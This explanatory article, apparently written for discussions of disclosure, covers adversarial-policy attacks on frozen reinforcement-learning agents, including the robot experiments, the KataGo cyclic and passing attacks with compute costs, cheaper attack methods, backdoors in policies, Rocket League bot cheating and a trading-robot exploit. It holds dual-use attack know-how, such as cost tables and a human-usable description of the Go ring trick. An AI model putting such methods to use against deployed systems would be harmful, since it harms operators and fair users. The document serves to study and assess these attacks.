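# Disclosing methods that attack deployed reinforcement learning policies

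## How one agent can be trained to defeat another

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards that measure how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. It learns a policy, which is a rule, now usually a neural network, that takes in the current situation and outputs the next action or a probability for each possible action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey, lists games, robotics, driving and energy management among the uses of reinforcement learning.

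In a phone app that learns to play draughts, the situation is the board, the action is a move, and the reward comes at the end of the game, positive for a win and negative for a loss. No developer can find human opponents for millions of games, so the program practises against copies of itself. This method, called self-play, is attractive because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. When the developer is satisfied, they freeze the weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) and ship the app. Every customer then faces the same deployed policy, which will treat a given position the same way until the next update.

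Now suppose one customer does not care about draughts and only wants to beat this app. He can try thousands of silly openings until he finds one the app always answers with a blunder. An adversarial policy is an agent trained to make one particular victim fail, using only the moves open to any participant. Its training automates the customer's search. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced this form of the idea in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) and tried it on simulated robots.

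### What sets it apart from other attacks

Most earlier attacks on trained policies altered the victim's inputs. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) changed the screen images fed to policies that played Atari games. In one Pong example, the policy missed the ball because of a change so small that it disappeared when they converted the image to ordinary 8-bit form. An attacker of this kind can also be a learned policy. *CIVA* (2026) describes one, PA-AD, that adds a change of limited size to each of the victim's observations and earns reward whenever the victim loses reward.

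Gleave and colleagues object that an attacker can rarely control the victim's sensors directly. A pedestrian can affect what a self-driving car's camera records by acting in the street, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. A trader can place orders that appear in a rival's market data, but cannot rewrite other traders' orders. An adversarial policy stays within these limits.

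An attacker can also tamper with the victim's training. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, deals with backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants in a policy and that lie dormant until a trigger appears. In some of the attacks it considers, the trigger is an altered input. In another, built for two-player contests, the trigger is an action by the opponent. To an observer, this last kind of backdoor looks just like an adversarial policy, since in both cases the opponent does something odd and the victim fails. But a backdoor requires someone to have tampered with the victim before its training was finished, whereas an adversarial policy exploits a flaw that nobody planted.

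An opponent can also win because it is the better player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), who attacked the Go program KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, would hesitate to call this an attack, because one could "attack" any program by training a copy of it for longer. They look for non-transitivity instead. In a transitive game, whoever beats a strong player also beats weaker ones. An adversarial policy breaks this pattern because it beats the victim but loses to an amateur whom the victim can beat.

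Their attacker passed this test. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it, and a public version that played over 2,300 games on an online server ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the online evidence is weakened because the attacker chose its moves as though its human opponents were KataGo. They conjecture that it would not have won many more games with a correct model of its opponents.

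An attacker that beats its victim but loses to an agent the victim beats must be exploiting something peculiar to that victim. The absence of such a loop doesn't rule out this kind of exploit, because the attacker might also play well in general.

### Why a fixed victim is an ordinary learning problem

Learning to beat an opponent that is also learning is hard, because a strategy that works now may fail once the opponent changes. This difficulty disappears when the victim's policy is frozen.

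Gleave and colleagues start from a two-player Markov game, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and both players' actions. The game has a set of states $S$, a set of attacker actions $A_\alpha$ and a set of victim actions $A_\nu$. A transition function $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and a reward function $R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s')$ gives the attacker's reward when the game moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. Neither function can be evaluated without the victim's action.

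Now fix the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$. In any state $s$ its action is a draw from a distribution that never changes, so the draw can move inside the rules of the game:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s'), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

On the left-hand sides only the attacker's action remains. The victim has become part of the environment, on a par with gravity or a slippery floor. What is left is a Markov decision process, the standard one-player problem of reinforcement learning, in which the attacker looks for the policy that maximises

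$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R'_\alpha\big(s^{(t)}, a_\alpha^{(t)}, s^{(t+1)}\big),$$

where the discount $\gamma$, a number just below one, makes early rewards count for slightly more than late ones. The attacker cannot write down $T_\alpha$, since it does not know $\pi_\nu$, but it does not have to. It can play the victim again and again and learn from what happens, and off-the-shelf algorithms do exactly that. (Most of the victims in the 2019 experiments carried a memory of earlier moments. For them, strictly speaking, the memory has to count as part of the state.)

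Treating the victim as part of the environment is not unique to work on adversarial policies. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) does so for a contest between an attacker and a detector, and Schott and colleagues do so for attackers that alter inputs. The step is valid only while the victim's policy stays fixed. If a developer changes the victim's weights, $T_\alpha$ changes and the attacker has to do some relearning. But Gleave and colleagues observe that developers of safety-critical systems typically validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining does not introduce new faults. Freezing the model keeps the safety test meaningful, but it also lets the attacker train against a fixed victim.

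How much the attacker can see of the victim varies, and researchers speak of three levels of access.

- With **black-box** access the attacker sees only the victim's actions. The derivation above needs no more than this, and it is what Gleave and colleagues assumed, with no limit on the number of games.
- **Gray-box** access means that the attacker can run the victim's network on inputs of its own choosing, without seeing the weights. Wang and colleagues assumed this, and it let their attacker look up the victim's likely replies while planning ahead. Anyone who can run a copy of the victim has it.
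- **White-box** access opens up the weights and internal activations. An attacker can then calculate which small change to an input does the most damage, as Huang and colleagues did in part of their work.

Terms such as "black-box" are not used quite consistently across the literature. The "black-box" attackers of Huang and colleagues had access to the environment in which the victim had trained, which is much more than being able to watch it play. They trained their own policies there, found inputs that fooled those policies, and found that many of the same inputs also fooled the victim.

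### The simulated robots of 2019

Gleave and colleagues took their victims from a public collection of policies for two-player games in a physics simulator. These policies were the best available at the time and had learned by self-play, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, 1.5 to 2.9 per cent as many, and training each one took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attackers received a reward only when a bout ended, positive for a win and negative for anything else.

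The clearest result came from the game *You Shall Not Pass*, in which a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of bouts. The attacker took the blocker's place and won 86%. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The researchers tested whether any sufficiently strange opponent would have had this effect, using one that moved at random and another that did not move at all. In *You Shall Not Pass*, each won less than 1% of the time, so the attacker had found a particular kind of strange behavior that worked. Such opponents won 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shoot-out between two robots, where winning is easier.

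A second check showed how the attack worked. The researchers "masked" the runner by replacing its information about the opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position, so that it could no longer see what the attacker was doing. The masked runner won 99% of its bouts against the same attacker, but against the normal blocker it did worse than before, with the blocker's share of wins rising from 47% to 78%. So seeing its opponent normally helps the runner, but the attacker won through what the runner saw. If the attacker had been physically obstructing the runner, the mask would have made little difference.

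The attackers did less well in some other games. In a sumo contest between humanoids, falling over means losing, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of lying on the floor. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45%, less than normal opponents did. The attacker also did poorly when the players had four-legged "ant" bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having fewer quantities to manipulate, since the victim observes 15 numbers describing an ant opponent's joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid. That is plausible, but a four-legged body must also be harder to knock off balance, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

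The 2019 experiments kept to zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because in a partly cooperative activity such as driving, even the best possible policy may be open to exploitation. A car that brakes for people who cut in is behaving correctly, but a driver who always cuts in will benefit from it. Later work has nevertheless moved towards such settings. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) run the attack through neutral third parties and report that it works in several environments, including a motorway driving simulator. Like the 2019 experiments, the driving test was run in simulation.

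### Why self-play leaves weaknesses behind

The victims' fragility is surprising because they had faced opponents throughout training. Theory also gives some reason to expect robustness. Idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own, and in a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium policy cannot be exploited.

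Exploitability has an exact definition. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it by letting the worst possible opponent play each side half the time. Let $V(p, q)$ be the first player's expected score when the first player follows policy $p$ and the second follows $q$. In a zero-sum game the second player then scores $-V(p, q)$. If the policy under test plays $\pi_1$ when it goes first and $\pi_2$ when it goes second, the most that any opponent can score against it is

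$$B_1 = \max_{p} V(p, \pi_2) \ \text{ going first}, \qquad B_2 = \max_{q} \big[-V(\pi_1, q)\big] \ \text{ going second}.$$

Exploitability is the average of the two, $(B_1 + B_2)/2$. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, a player who always shows rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, and a player who picks each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

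Rock-paper-scissors also shows how self-play can go wrong. A learner that favours rock teaches its copy to favour paper, which teaches the first to favour scissors, and the cycle repeats. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) restates the classical result that, under the simplest learning rule, the players orbit the equilibrium forever. Their average over time converges to it, but developers of large neural networks keep the last version rather than an average, so they ship one point on the orbit.

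Self-play can also fail without cycling. Two copies of one program share their blind spots, so a mistake that neither knows how to exploit goes uncorrected in training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect that playing an opponent identical in strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave the program stuck. They reached this explanation by elimination, after finding that a different network architecture had the same flaw, so self-play is only a likely cause. Gleave and colleagues similarly suggest that self-play between their robots may settle on strategies that neither player can improve with a small change, while an attacker that starts learning from a random point is probably far from those strategies. For example, a runner whose training opponents never lay down would not have learned to run past one on the floor.

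Some recent evidence is more favourable to self-play. Rudolph and colleagues computed exact exploitability for seven algorithms on five games, over 7,000 training runs. When properly tuned, general-purpose learning methods in self-play did at least as well as methods designed around game-theoretic guarantees. Self-play's poor reputation may therefore be partly due to poor tuning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that in the bluffing game Liar's Poker, attackers trained against fixed versions of a program had more difficulty the longer the program had practised against itself.

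These results offer limited reassurance about larger games. The five games studied are small enough for a computer to work out the worst possible opponent. Go, with approximately $10^{172}$ possible states, is far too large for this, and the only practical measure for policies of that size is to train an attacker and see how well it does. This gives a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is, so a failed attack doesn't rule out a successful one by a different attacker, and the attackers in Liar's Poker were quite small networks. In a two-player fighting game, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports success rates of 0.96 and 0.91, depending on the side played, for attackers against policies that had learned independently. Training against a varied population of opponents helped, but human players could still beat the resulting policies rather consistently by staying on the defensive and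 timing their low kicks.

A developer therefore cannot tell from how a policy was trained whether it has a weakness of this kind. Someone has to test for it, and Gleave and colleagues recommended their method for this purpose and published the code. A tester who finds a specific weakness, such as a robot that falls over when its opponent lies down, can report it to the policy's developer. But the tester also has an attack method that can be used against any frozen policy the user can play often enough, including policies whose developers the tester has never heard of. The tester then has to decide what to disclose, to whom, and when.

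## What it costs to train an attacker, and what makes it cheaper

Training an attacker takes computing time, which researchers usually measure in GPU-days. A GPU-day is one day of running a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains most neural networks. Training also takes interactions with the victim, which can be games, time steps or single queries. Access to the victim matters too, since an attacker who can run the victim's network can learn more about it than one who can only watch it play. Finally, somebody needs the expertise to set up the training and notice when it is going wrong.

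A method can reduce one of these without reducing the others, so calling an attack "efficient" means little without saying which one it reduces. A customer who has the draughts app on his own computer can play it as often as his processors allow, so a method that needs fewer games helps him only by saving processor time. If the app runs on the developer's server, the developer pays for the victim's share of the computing, but every game takes real time and may leave a trace in the server's logs. This attacker cares a great deal about the number of games and much less about cheap GPUs. Someone who has never trained a network may be unable to take advantage of either fewer games or cheaper GPUs.

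Attackers can sometimes make up for limited access to a victim by interacting with it more. The attack by Wang and colleagues on KataGo used gray-box access to predict KataGo's replies. They point out that an attacker could instead train a separate network to predict the replies from games alone. But earlier work needed tens of millions of time steps to imitate simulated robots this way, and Wang and colleagues expect Go to need more.

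### How the KataGo attack works

The robot attackers of 2019 took only hours to train. KataGo, a free program that plays Go far better than any human, was a much harder target. Its network's two main outputs are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo uses both to search a tree of possible future positions before each move. Each step of this search is called a visit, and more visits generally make KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues estimated that the strongest network available at the time played like a top-100 European player without search, and that it played much better than the best humans when it used 4,096 visits per move.

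The attacker's training procedure was adapted from the one used to train KataGo. KataGo learned by self-play, but the attacker played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to play like KataGo.

The attacker's search also had to change. A Go program that plans ahead has to predict its opponent's replies. In self-play it can use its own network for this, because the opponent is the same network, but an attacker that did so would be planning against a copy of itself instead of KataGo. So whenever the attacker's search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, it ran KataGo's network on that position and sampled a reply from the resulting probabilities. This is a shortcut, since the real KataGo searches before it replies. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each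 of these positions. It predicts the replies better, but it multiplies the compute needed for training by the number of visits KataGo's search makes.

The attacker's network started with random weights, partly to encourage it to find weaknesses rather than become a stronger ordinary player. A random player almost always loses to KataGo, and an attacker that never wins learns little from the results of its games. KataGo's training procedure reduces this problem because it also trains the network to make other predictions, such as which player will own each point on the board, and the network can learn these from lost games.

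Wang and colleagues addressed the rest of the problem with a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers publish versions of its network from throughout its training. The attacker began on an early version and moved to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. In the longer of the two training runs, once the attacker could beat the strongest network without search, the researchers gave the victim 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, doubling up to 131,072. The threshold for moving on rose to 75%. If a developer had published only the final version of a program, an attacker could still vary the amount of search but would have no weak early versions to start from.

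### What the KataGo attack cost

The first training run produced an attacker that won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass (decline to move) too early, then passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Training this "passing attacker" took 20.4 GPU-days, measured on the V100 chip that Wang and colleagues use as their unit, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

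The passing attacker took little compute to train, partly because its target was so limited. When KataGo searched with just 8 visits per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%, although it rose back to 88% when the attacker used the more compute-intensive search that fully simulates KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while this could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

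They repeated the training against KataGo with this rule in place and got a different attacker, the "cyclic attacker", which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. The attacker also works without the rule, winning 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million. Training the cyclic attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, which is 14% of the compute used to train KataGo and 109 times the compute used to train the passing attacker.

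The cyclic attacker used 109 times as much computing time as the passing attacker but played only 11 times as many games (1.01 million, compared with about 91,800). That is around 190 GPU-seconds per game for the cyclic attacker and 19 for the passing one. The cyclic attacker's games needed more computing time because its later opponents searched much more deeply, and anyone who trains an attacker on their own machines has to run the victim's search as well. As a result, the cyclic attacker used 14% as much computing time as KataGo's training but played less than 2% as many games.

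The 14% may be too high, because Wang and colleagues intended their estimate of KataGo's training, 15,881 GPU-days, as a lower bound. The percentage also depends on which version of KataGo is used for comparison, since KataGo kept training long after it became very strong. An early version beat ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, after only 513 GPU-days of training, and the cyclic attacker took more than four times as much. The number of GPU-days is therefore more useful than the percentage for judging who could train such an attacker.

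Someone who only wants to win most games can also stop training early, after using about a third of the full compute. After 750 GPU-days, the cyclic attacker won 64.6% of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 it won 94%. The remaining 1,017 GPU-days raised this to only 95.7%, though much of that training was against opponents that searched even more deeply.

### From GPU-days to money

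The table converts these amounts of compute into hours and into the time that one A6000, a workstation graphics card, would need. Wang and colleagues estimated the GPU-days and measured the win rates. They also found an A6000 to be 1.704 times as fast as a V100 at this task. The other columns are calculated from those figures.

| Attacker | Win rate | V100 GPU-days | V100 GPU-hours | Time on one A6000 | The same, if ten times cheaper |
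|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing attacker | 99.9%, no search | 20.4 | 490 | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| Cyclic attacker, stopped early | 64.6%, 4,096 visits | 750 | 18,000 | 1.2 years | 44 days |
| Cyclic attacker, stopped later | 94%, 4,096 visits | 1,206 | 28,900 | 1.9 years | 71 days |
| Cyclic attacker, fully trained | 95.7%, 4,096 visits | 2,223 | 53,400 | 3.6 years | 130 days |

(The cyclic attacker's win rates here are against KataGo with the rule about passing.)

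GPU rental prices vary with the provider, the contract and the chip, so suppose that a V100 costs one dollar an hour, a round number rather than a market price. The passing attacker then costs about $490 to train and the fully trained cyclic attacker about $53,400. A method ten times as efficient would reduce these totals to about $49 and $5,340. All of these figures scale with the actual rental price.

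A tenfold saving would probably matter much more for the cyclic attacker than for the passing attacker. Many hobbyists could already afford the $490 to train the passing attacker, and anyone with a suitable graphics card could train it at home in less than two weeks. Cutting the price to $49 would make the attack more convenient but wouldn't open it to many more people. At $53,400, the cyclic attacker is a project for a company, a funded laboratory or a criminal group that expects a return. A determined individual could afford it if the price fell to $5,340, and someone with one graphics card could finish training in about four months instead of three and a half years.

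More generally, if an attack costs $C$, a tenfold saving makes it affordable to people with budgets between $C/10$ and $C$, provided they already have the necessary access and expertise. There may be many of these people or hardly any. The examples above are not based on a survey of potential attackers' budgets, so they show only how the effect depends on the starting price.

The computing bill covers only the training runs that produced the attackers. It also excludes abandoned experiments and the work of the paper's eleven authors, one of whom was a Go expert. Wang and colleagues released their code in a packaged form with instructions for running it, so the next person to attack KataGo does not have to repeat that work and can manage with much less expertise, even if the price of computing stays the same.

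### Cheaper adversarial policies

Trial and error is slow if the only reward comes at the end of a game and the attacker hardly ever wins. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, address this by paying the attacker a bonus for exploring. Let $J(\pi)$ be the attacker's ordinary objective, which gets higher as the victim succeeds less often. Their method maximises

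$$J(\pi) + \tau B(\pi),$$

where $B$ is the exploration bonus and $\tau$ sets its weight. In one version the bonus is the entropy of the states that the attacker and victim visit,

$$B(\pi) = -\sum_s d(s)\ln d(s),$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$. Entropy is highest when the time is spread evenly, so the attacker earns more for bringing about a wide range of situations. Nobody can count visits to every possible position of two humanoid robots, so the method estimates how rare a state is from its distance to similar recorded states.

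Another version rewards situations that are unusual compared with all of the attacker's training so far, and a third rewards behaviour that differs from the attacker's earlier policies. The last version draws the victim towards a state where it is likely to fail. By default, that state is the victim's starting position. This makes sense when the victim is a runner, because a runner that stays near the start never reaches the finish line.

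A bonus for exploring can distract the attacker once it has found a weakness, so Zheng and colleagues adjust the bonus's weight, $\tau$, during training, lowering it when an update leaves the attacker doing worse against the victim. This saves the user from testing many schedules for $\tau$ by hand, which would take a lot of computing and interaction.

In the running-and-blocking game *You Shall Not Pass*, the method won 83.91% of bouts, compared with 59% for the 2019 method when Zheng and colleagues ran it. But Gleave and colleagues had originally reported 86% for their 2019 method in this game. Differences in the victims, the amount of training or luck between runs could explain the gap between 59% and 86%. Success rates also don't measure how many bouts an attacker needed in training. Some of the improvement may come from better blocking rather than from finding flaws in the victim, since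 Zheng and colleagues describe the new attacker as learning "a natural blocking skill" where the old one collapsed on the ground.

Exploration bonuses are general-purpose. An alternative is to give the attacker a better reward for the particular game, but designing one normally takes someone who understands both the game and reinforcement learning. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) instead gave a description of the game to GPT-4o, a language model, and had it write four candidate reward functions as code. They briefly trained an attacker with each candidate, then had GPT-4o compare the results and pick the best as the basis for the next round. Four rounds were enough, with 32 calls to the model in all. The resulting reward for sumo gave points for staying upright and for unbalancing the opponent, and put more weight on aggression as the attacker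 started to win.

The second part of their method looks for critical moments, when a mistake by the victim does the most damage. The researchers replaced the victim's action with a random one at a limited number of moments, and trained a selector to choose the moments when this would hurt the victim most. In sumo, random actions at the selected moments raised the victim's failure rate from 65% to 88%, while the same number at arbitrary moments raised it only to 68%. The attacker then received extra reward for changing the victim's behaviour at such moments while changing what the victim saw as little as possible.

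The success rates, all from simulations, let the two parts be compared.

| Simulated task | 2019 method | With reward written by GPT-4o | With critical moments as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo | 37% | 60% | 65% |
| *You Shall Not Pass* | 51% | 80% | 85% |
| Penalty shoot-out | 68% | 87% | 91% |
| Merging onto a motorway | 33% | 53% | 60% |
| Leaving a motorway | 28% | 51% | 55% |
| Being cut off from a slip road | 27% | 51% | 54% |

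Most of the improvement came from the reward, which added 19 to 29 percentage points over the simplest earlier method but only 6 to 18 over a stronger one. The critical moments added 3 to 7. The 2019 method scored 51% in *You Shall Not Pass* here, compared with 86% and 59% in two other papers, so percentages from different papers in this field are not safe to compare.

Jiang and colleagues' method mainly reduces the expertise an attacker needs. It makes few calls to GPT-4o, but it tests four candidate reward functions in each of four rounds. That means 16 trial training runs before the main one begins, each using computing time and interactions. The method also needs more access than its "black-box" label suggests. The instructions to GPT-4o allow the reward code to run the victim's policy on altered inputs, which is gray-box access, although the finished reward functions printed in the paper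 don't do this. The search for critical moments, as they describe it, also requires the attacker to override the victim's actions during training. An ordinary opponent can't do this, so the attacker needs a copy of the victim in a simulator the attacker controls.

### Savings in attacks on inputs and signals

The clearest figures for how many interactions a technique saves come from attacks that alter the victim's inputs. An adversarial policy can't use these attacks directly, but some of the techniques might work for it too.

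One such technique is to learn a model of the environment and train the attacker in it. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacks policies that control simulated bodies from camera images, and it does so by slightly changing the pixels. It trains one network to estimate the victim's future reward and another to produce image changes that lower this estimate. A third network, the world model, learns from recorded play to predict the next image and reward, so part of the training can use predicted sequences of four steps.

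The attack needed 160,000 interactions with the environment and 800,000 queries to the victim. Two earlier methods needed about 4 million of each, which is about 25 times as many interactions and 5 times as many queries. In a running task, the attack cut the victim's average reward from 859 to under 2.

The world model accounts for only part of this saving. When Huang, Jin and colleagues removed it, interactions with the environment rose from 160,000 to 800,000, but victim queries stayed at 800,000. The world model can supply the next image, but the attacker still has to query the real victim to learn its action, so the saving in victim queries must come from elsewhere in the design. Huang, Jin and colleagues argue that the earlier methods did poorly because they learned by trial and error which of some 21,000 pixel values to change, while theirs uses the estimated reward to calculate a useful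 direction in which to change them.

The world model helps an attacker who has the victim on their own computer but finds the simulator slow. An attacker who can query the victim only a limited number of times gets no help from it and needs an imitation of the victim instead. The evidence for this approach is weaker. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier adversarial policy that used such an imitation and report that it reached 60% in *You Shall Not Pass*, against 59% for the 2019 method in their own tests.

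Other methods save time only during the attack itself. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to produce a series of input changes, each depending on the ones before it. The network takes 1.5 to 2.6 milliseconds per change, while the methods it was compared with took roughly 4 to 19. This speed could matter against a victim that acts many times a second.

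The attack's speed depends on having recordings of earlier attacks to learn from, and its results kept improving noticeably up to about 30,000 recorded episodes. The quality of the recordings also matters. With 20,000 recordings of successful attacks on the Atari game Seaquest, the attack cut one victim's score from 2,385 to 360, but with the same number of recordings of random interference, the score fell only to 2,326. He and colleagues sorted their recordings by how much damage an existing white-box attack had done, so the fast attack depends on first running a more demanding one.

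Good timing may also reduce how much an attacker has to interfere, which may make the attack harder to notice but doesn't make the attacker cheaper to train. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) describes an attacker that learns when to jam a controller's signals to cause a crash with as little jamming as possible. The victims were all simulated, and they were standard controllers built from a mathematical formula, not trained policies. On two simple balancing tasks, learning brought no benefit over jamming from the first moment. On a simulated quadrotor drone, the learned attacker caused a crash in every episode, while a simpler attacker needed 2.7 times as much jamming and succeeded only 58% of the time. Even there, the learned attacker waited only a moment before starting, and its advantage came with splitting the jamming into separate bursts.

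### What the simulators leave out

In nearly all of these experiments, the attacker had free and unlimited interaction with the victim. Go is a partial exception because a copy of KataGo on a researcher's machine is the same program that other people use, and games against it follow the usual rules. The amount of training needed against the copy is therefore a realistic measure of what attacking KataGo requires. For a robot or a car, the simulator only approximates the real thing, and an attacker trained in it may need more practice against the actual machine.

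Without a copy of the victim policy, the number of interactions can matter far more than the computing bill. Suppose that an online Go service allows one game at a time and each game takes ten minutes. The cyclic attacker's 1.01 million games would take 19 years, and the passing attacker's 91,800 games would take nearly two. Cheaper GPUs would not shorten this, but if the passing attacker needed only a tenth as many games, it would finish in about two months. The service might also close an account that played the same strange opening thousands of times.

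Outside games, someone practising against a trading program would lose money on most early attempts, and someone practising against real cars would risk a collision each time. The simulated experiments leave out these losses and rarely measure the risk of discovery. Peng and colleagues, whose attacks work through neutral third parties, found that using more attacking agents made the attack stronger, but warn that using too many makes it easier to detect. An attacker who has to stay unnoticed may therefore have to accept a weaker attack, or spend longer training a single agent to be as effective as several.

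## Who could attack a deployed policy, and with what result

An attacker who accepts these costs and risks must expect something in return. The customer who wants to beat the draughts app can practise on it all day, but a win earns him nothing. Even if the app's maker offered a cash prize, he would have an easier way to get it, which is to copy his moves from a stronger draughts program. For real misuse, several conditions have to hold together:

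- a learned policy is in use and stays the same long enough for someone to study it;
- the attacker can act in the same environment, as an opponent, a customer or a passer-by;
- the attacker can practise on the policy or on a good enough copy;
- the attacker gains when the policy fails;
- the attacker has no easier way to get the same gain.

Laboratory experiments test whether a trained attacker works, but rarely whether it would work better for a thief than a stolen password.

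### Games and the Rocket League bot

Online games give attackers easy access to deployed policies and plenty of chances to practice. KataGo runs on all the major Go servers, according to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 explainer of the attack on it, and anyone can download a copy. But most cheaters want to beat other people, and they can do that without attacking a policy, by letting a strong program play for them.

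PC Gamer's *Uh oh, people are now using AI to cheat in Rocket League* reports that players used a bot called Nexto in ranked matches of Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football. Nexto learned by reinforcement learning, playing against itself for about 250,000 hours of game time, according to *Gamers are using AI to cheat in Rocket League*. Its developers said it played at the level of the top 1 per cent of players. They had released it for offline use only, but someone wrote tools that bypassed the restriction.

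Psyonix, the game's developer, attributed the cheating to "a small number of players", while PC Gamer's *Psyonix unleashes 'banwave' against the Rocket League bot menace* called it widespread. Psyonix banned a number of accounts in early 2023 and said the bans should cover the vast majority of accounts that had used bots. OECD's *AI Bots Used for Cheating in Rocket League Competitive Matches* (2023), an entry in an AI incident monitor, treats the episode as a harm to fair competition.

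The cheaters used Nexto, a bot trained with reinforcement learning, rather than attacking it, so it was the honest players who had a reason to look for its weaknesses. PC Gamer reported one, that it was poor at kickoffs. One of Nexto's makers said such bots usually learn kickoffs early in training and then lose the skill as the rest of their game improves.

The maker also called Nexto "exceptionally hard to make". The cheats avoided all that work by reusing a finished policy.

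### What carried over from one Go program to another

Researchers have come closest to attacking a stranger's deployed policy in the game of Go. One of the researchers behind the KataGo attack, a Go expert, learned the cyclic attack by studying the attacker's games. He then used it against JBXKata005, a bot unconnected with the research and the strongest then available on the KGS Go server. Wang and colleagues report that he won 14 of 15 games without help from a computer. He also won when the bot began with nine extra stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

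The trick depends on liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones. A group with no liberties is removed from the board. The attacker builds a small, living group inside the bot's territory and lets the bot surround it with a ring of stones. He then loosely surrounds the ring and fills its liberties, while the bot plays elsewhere instead of rescuing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or two before it loses the stones.

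These 14 wins show that a person can imitate the attack and that it works against somebody else's set-up. They are not evidence that the attack transfers between programs, because JBXKata005 was a customised version of KataGo.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the cyclic attacker could beat two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, too few wins to tell whether the two rates really differ. The attacker was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, and the new opponents often played different moves.

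Even 3.5% is far more than a player that loses to novices should manage. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated $d$ points below an opponent can expect to score

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}.$$

A score of 3.5% corresponds to a gap of about 576 Elo points. In a comment on the explainer, a co-author of the paper points out that someone who scored 3.5% against the world's top-rated human would rank among the best 250 players, and ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human.

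Human players were better than the attacker at using the trick against other programs. The expert beat Leela Zero while it was using 100,000 visits per move, and other people have since used the trick against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The programs therefore share the weakness much more than one would infer from the attacker's win rates. David Wu, KataGo's developer, tried Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions and found that all three badly misjudged rings.

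Wu suggests a reason in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, which he is more than 70% confident is broadly right. These programs use convolutional networks, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. To count a group's liberties, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can keep circulating and count the same liberties two or three times. Wu thinks that large rings come up naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

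The trick worked on FineArt, a closed program that outsiders cannot download. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could learn an attack on an open program and then use it on a closed one. How far this applies outside Go depends on how similar the systems are. The Go programs use the same type of network and much the same training method. If a company's policy is unlike any public one, an attacker has less to practise on.

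Attackers can also use the method without a computer. Someone has to pay for the training once, but the resulting instructions fit into a paragraph. Following them still takes skill. The expert was roughly a sixth-dan amateur, which the explainer compares to an international master in chess, and it says its readers probably couldn't carry out the attack themselves.

### Two day traders and a broker's robot

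Trading gives an attacker a much better reason to look for mistakes. Between November 2007 and March 2008, two Norwegian day traders made money from a flaw in a share-trading robot run by the broker Timber Hill. They did not know each other and had found the flaw independently. The judgment of Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett, 2012) describes how they used it.

The robot was a market maker, so it offered to buy shares at one price and sell them at a slightly higher one, earning the difference. It raised both prices whenever someone bought from it, no matter how few shares they bought.

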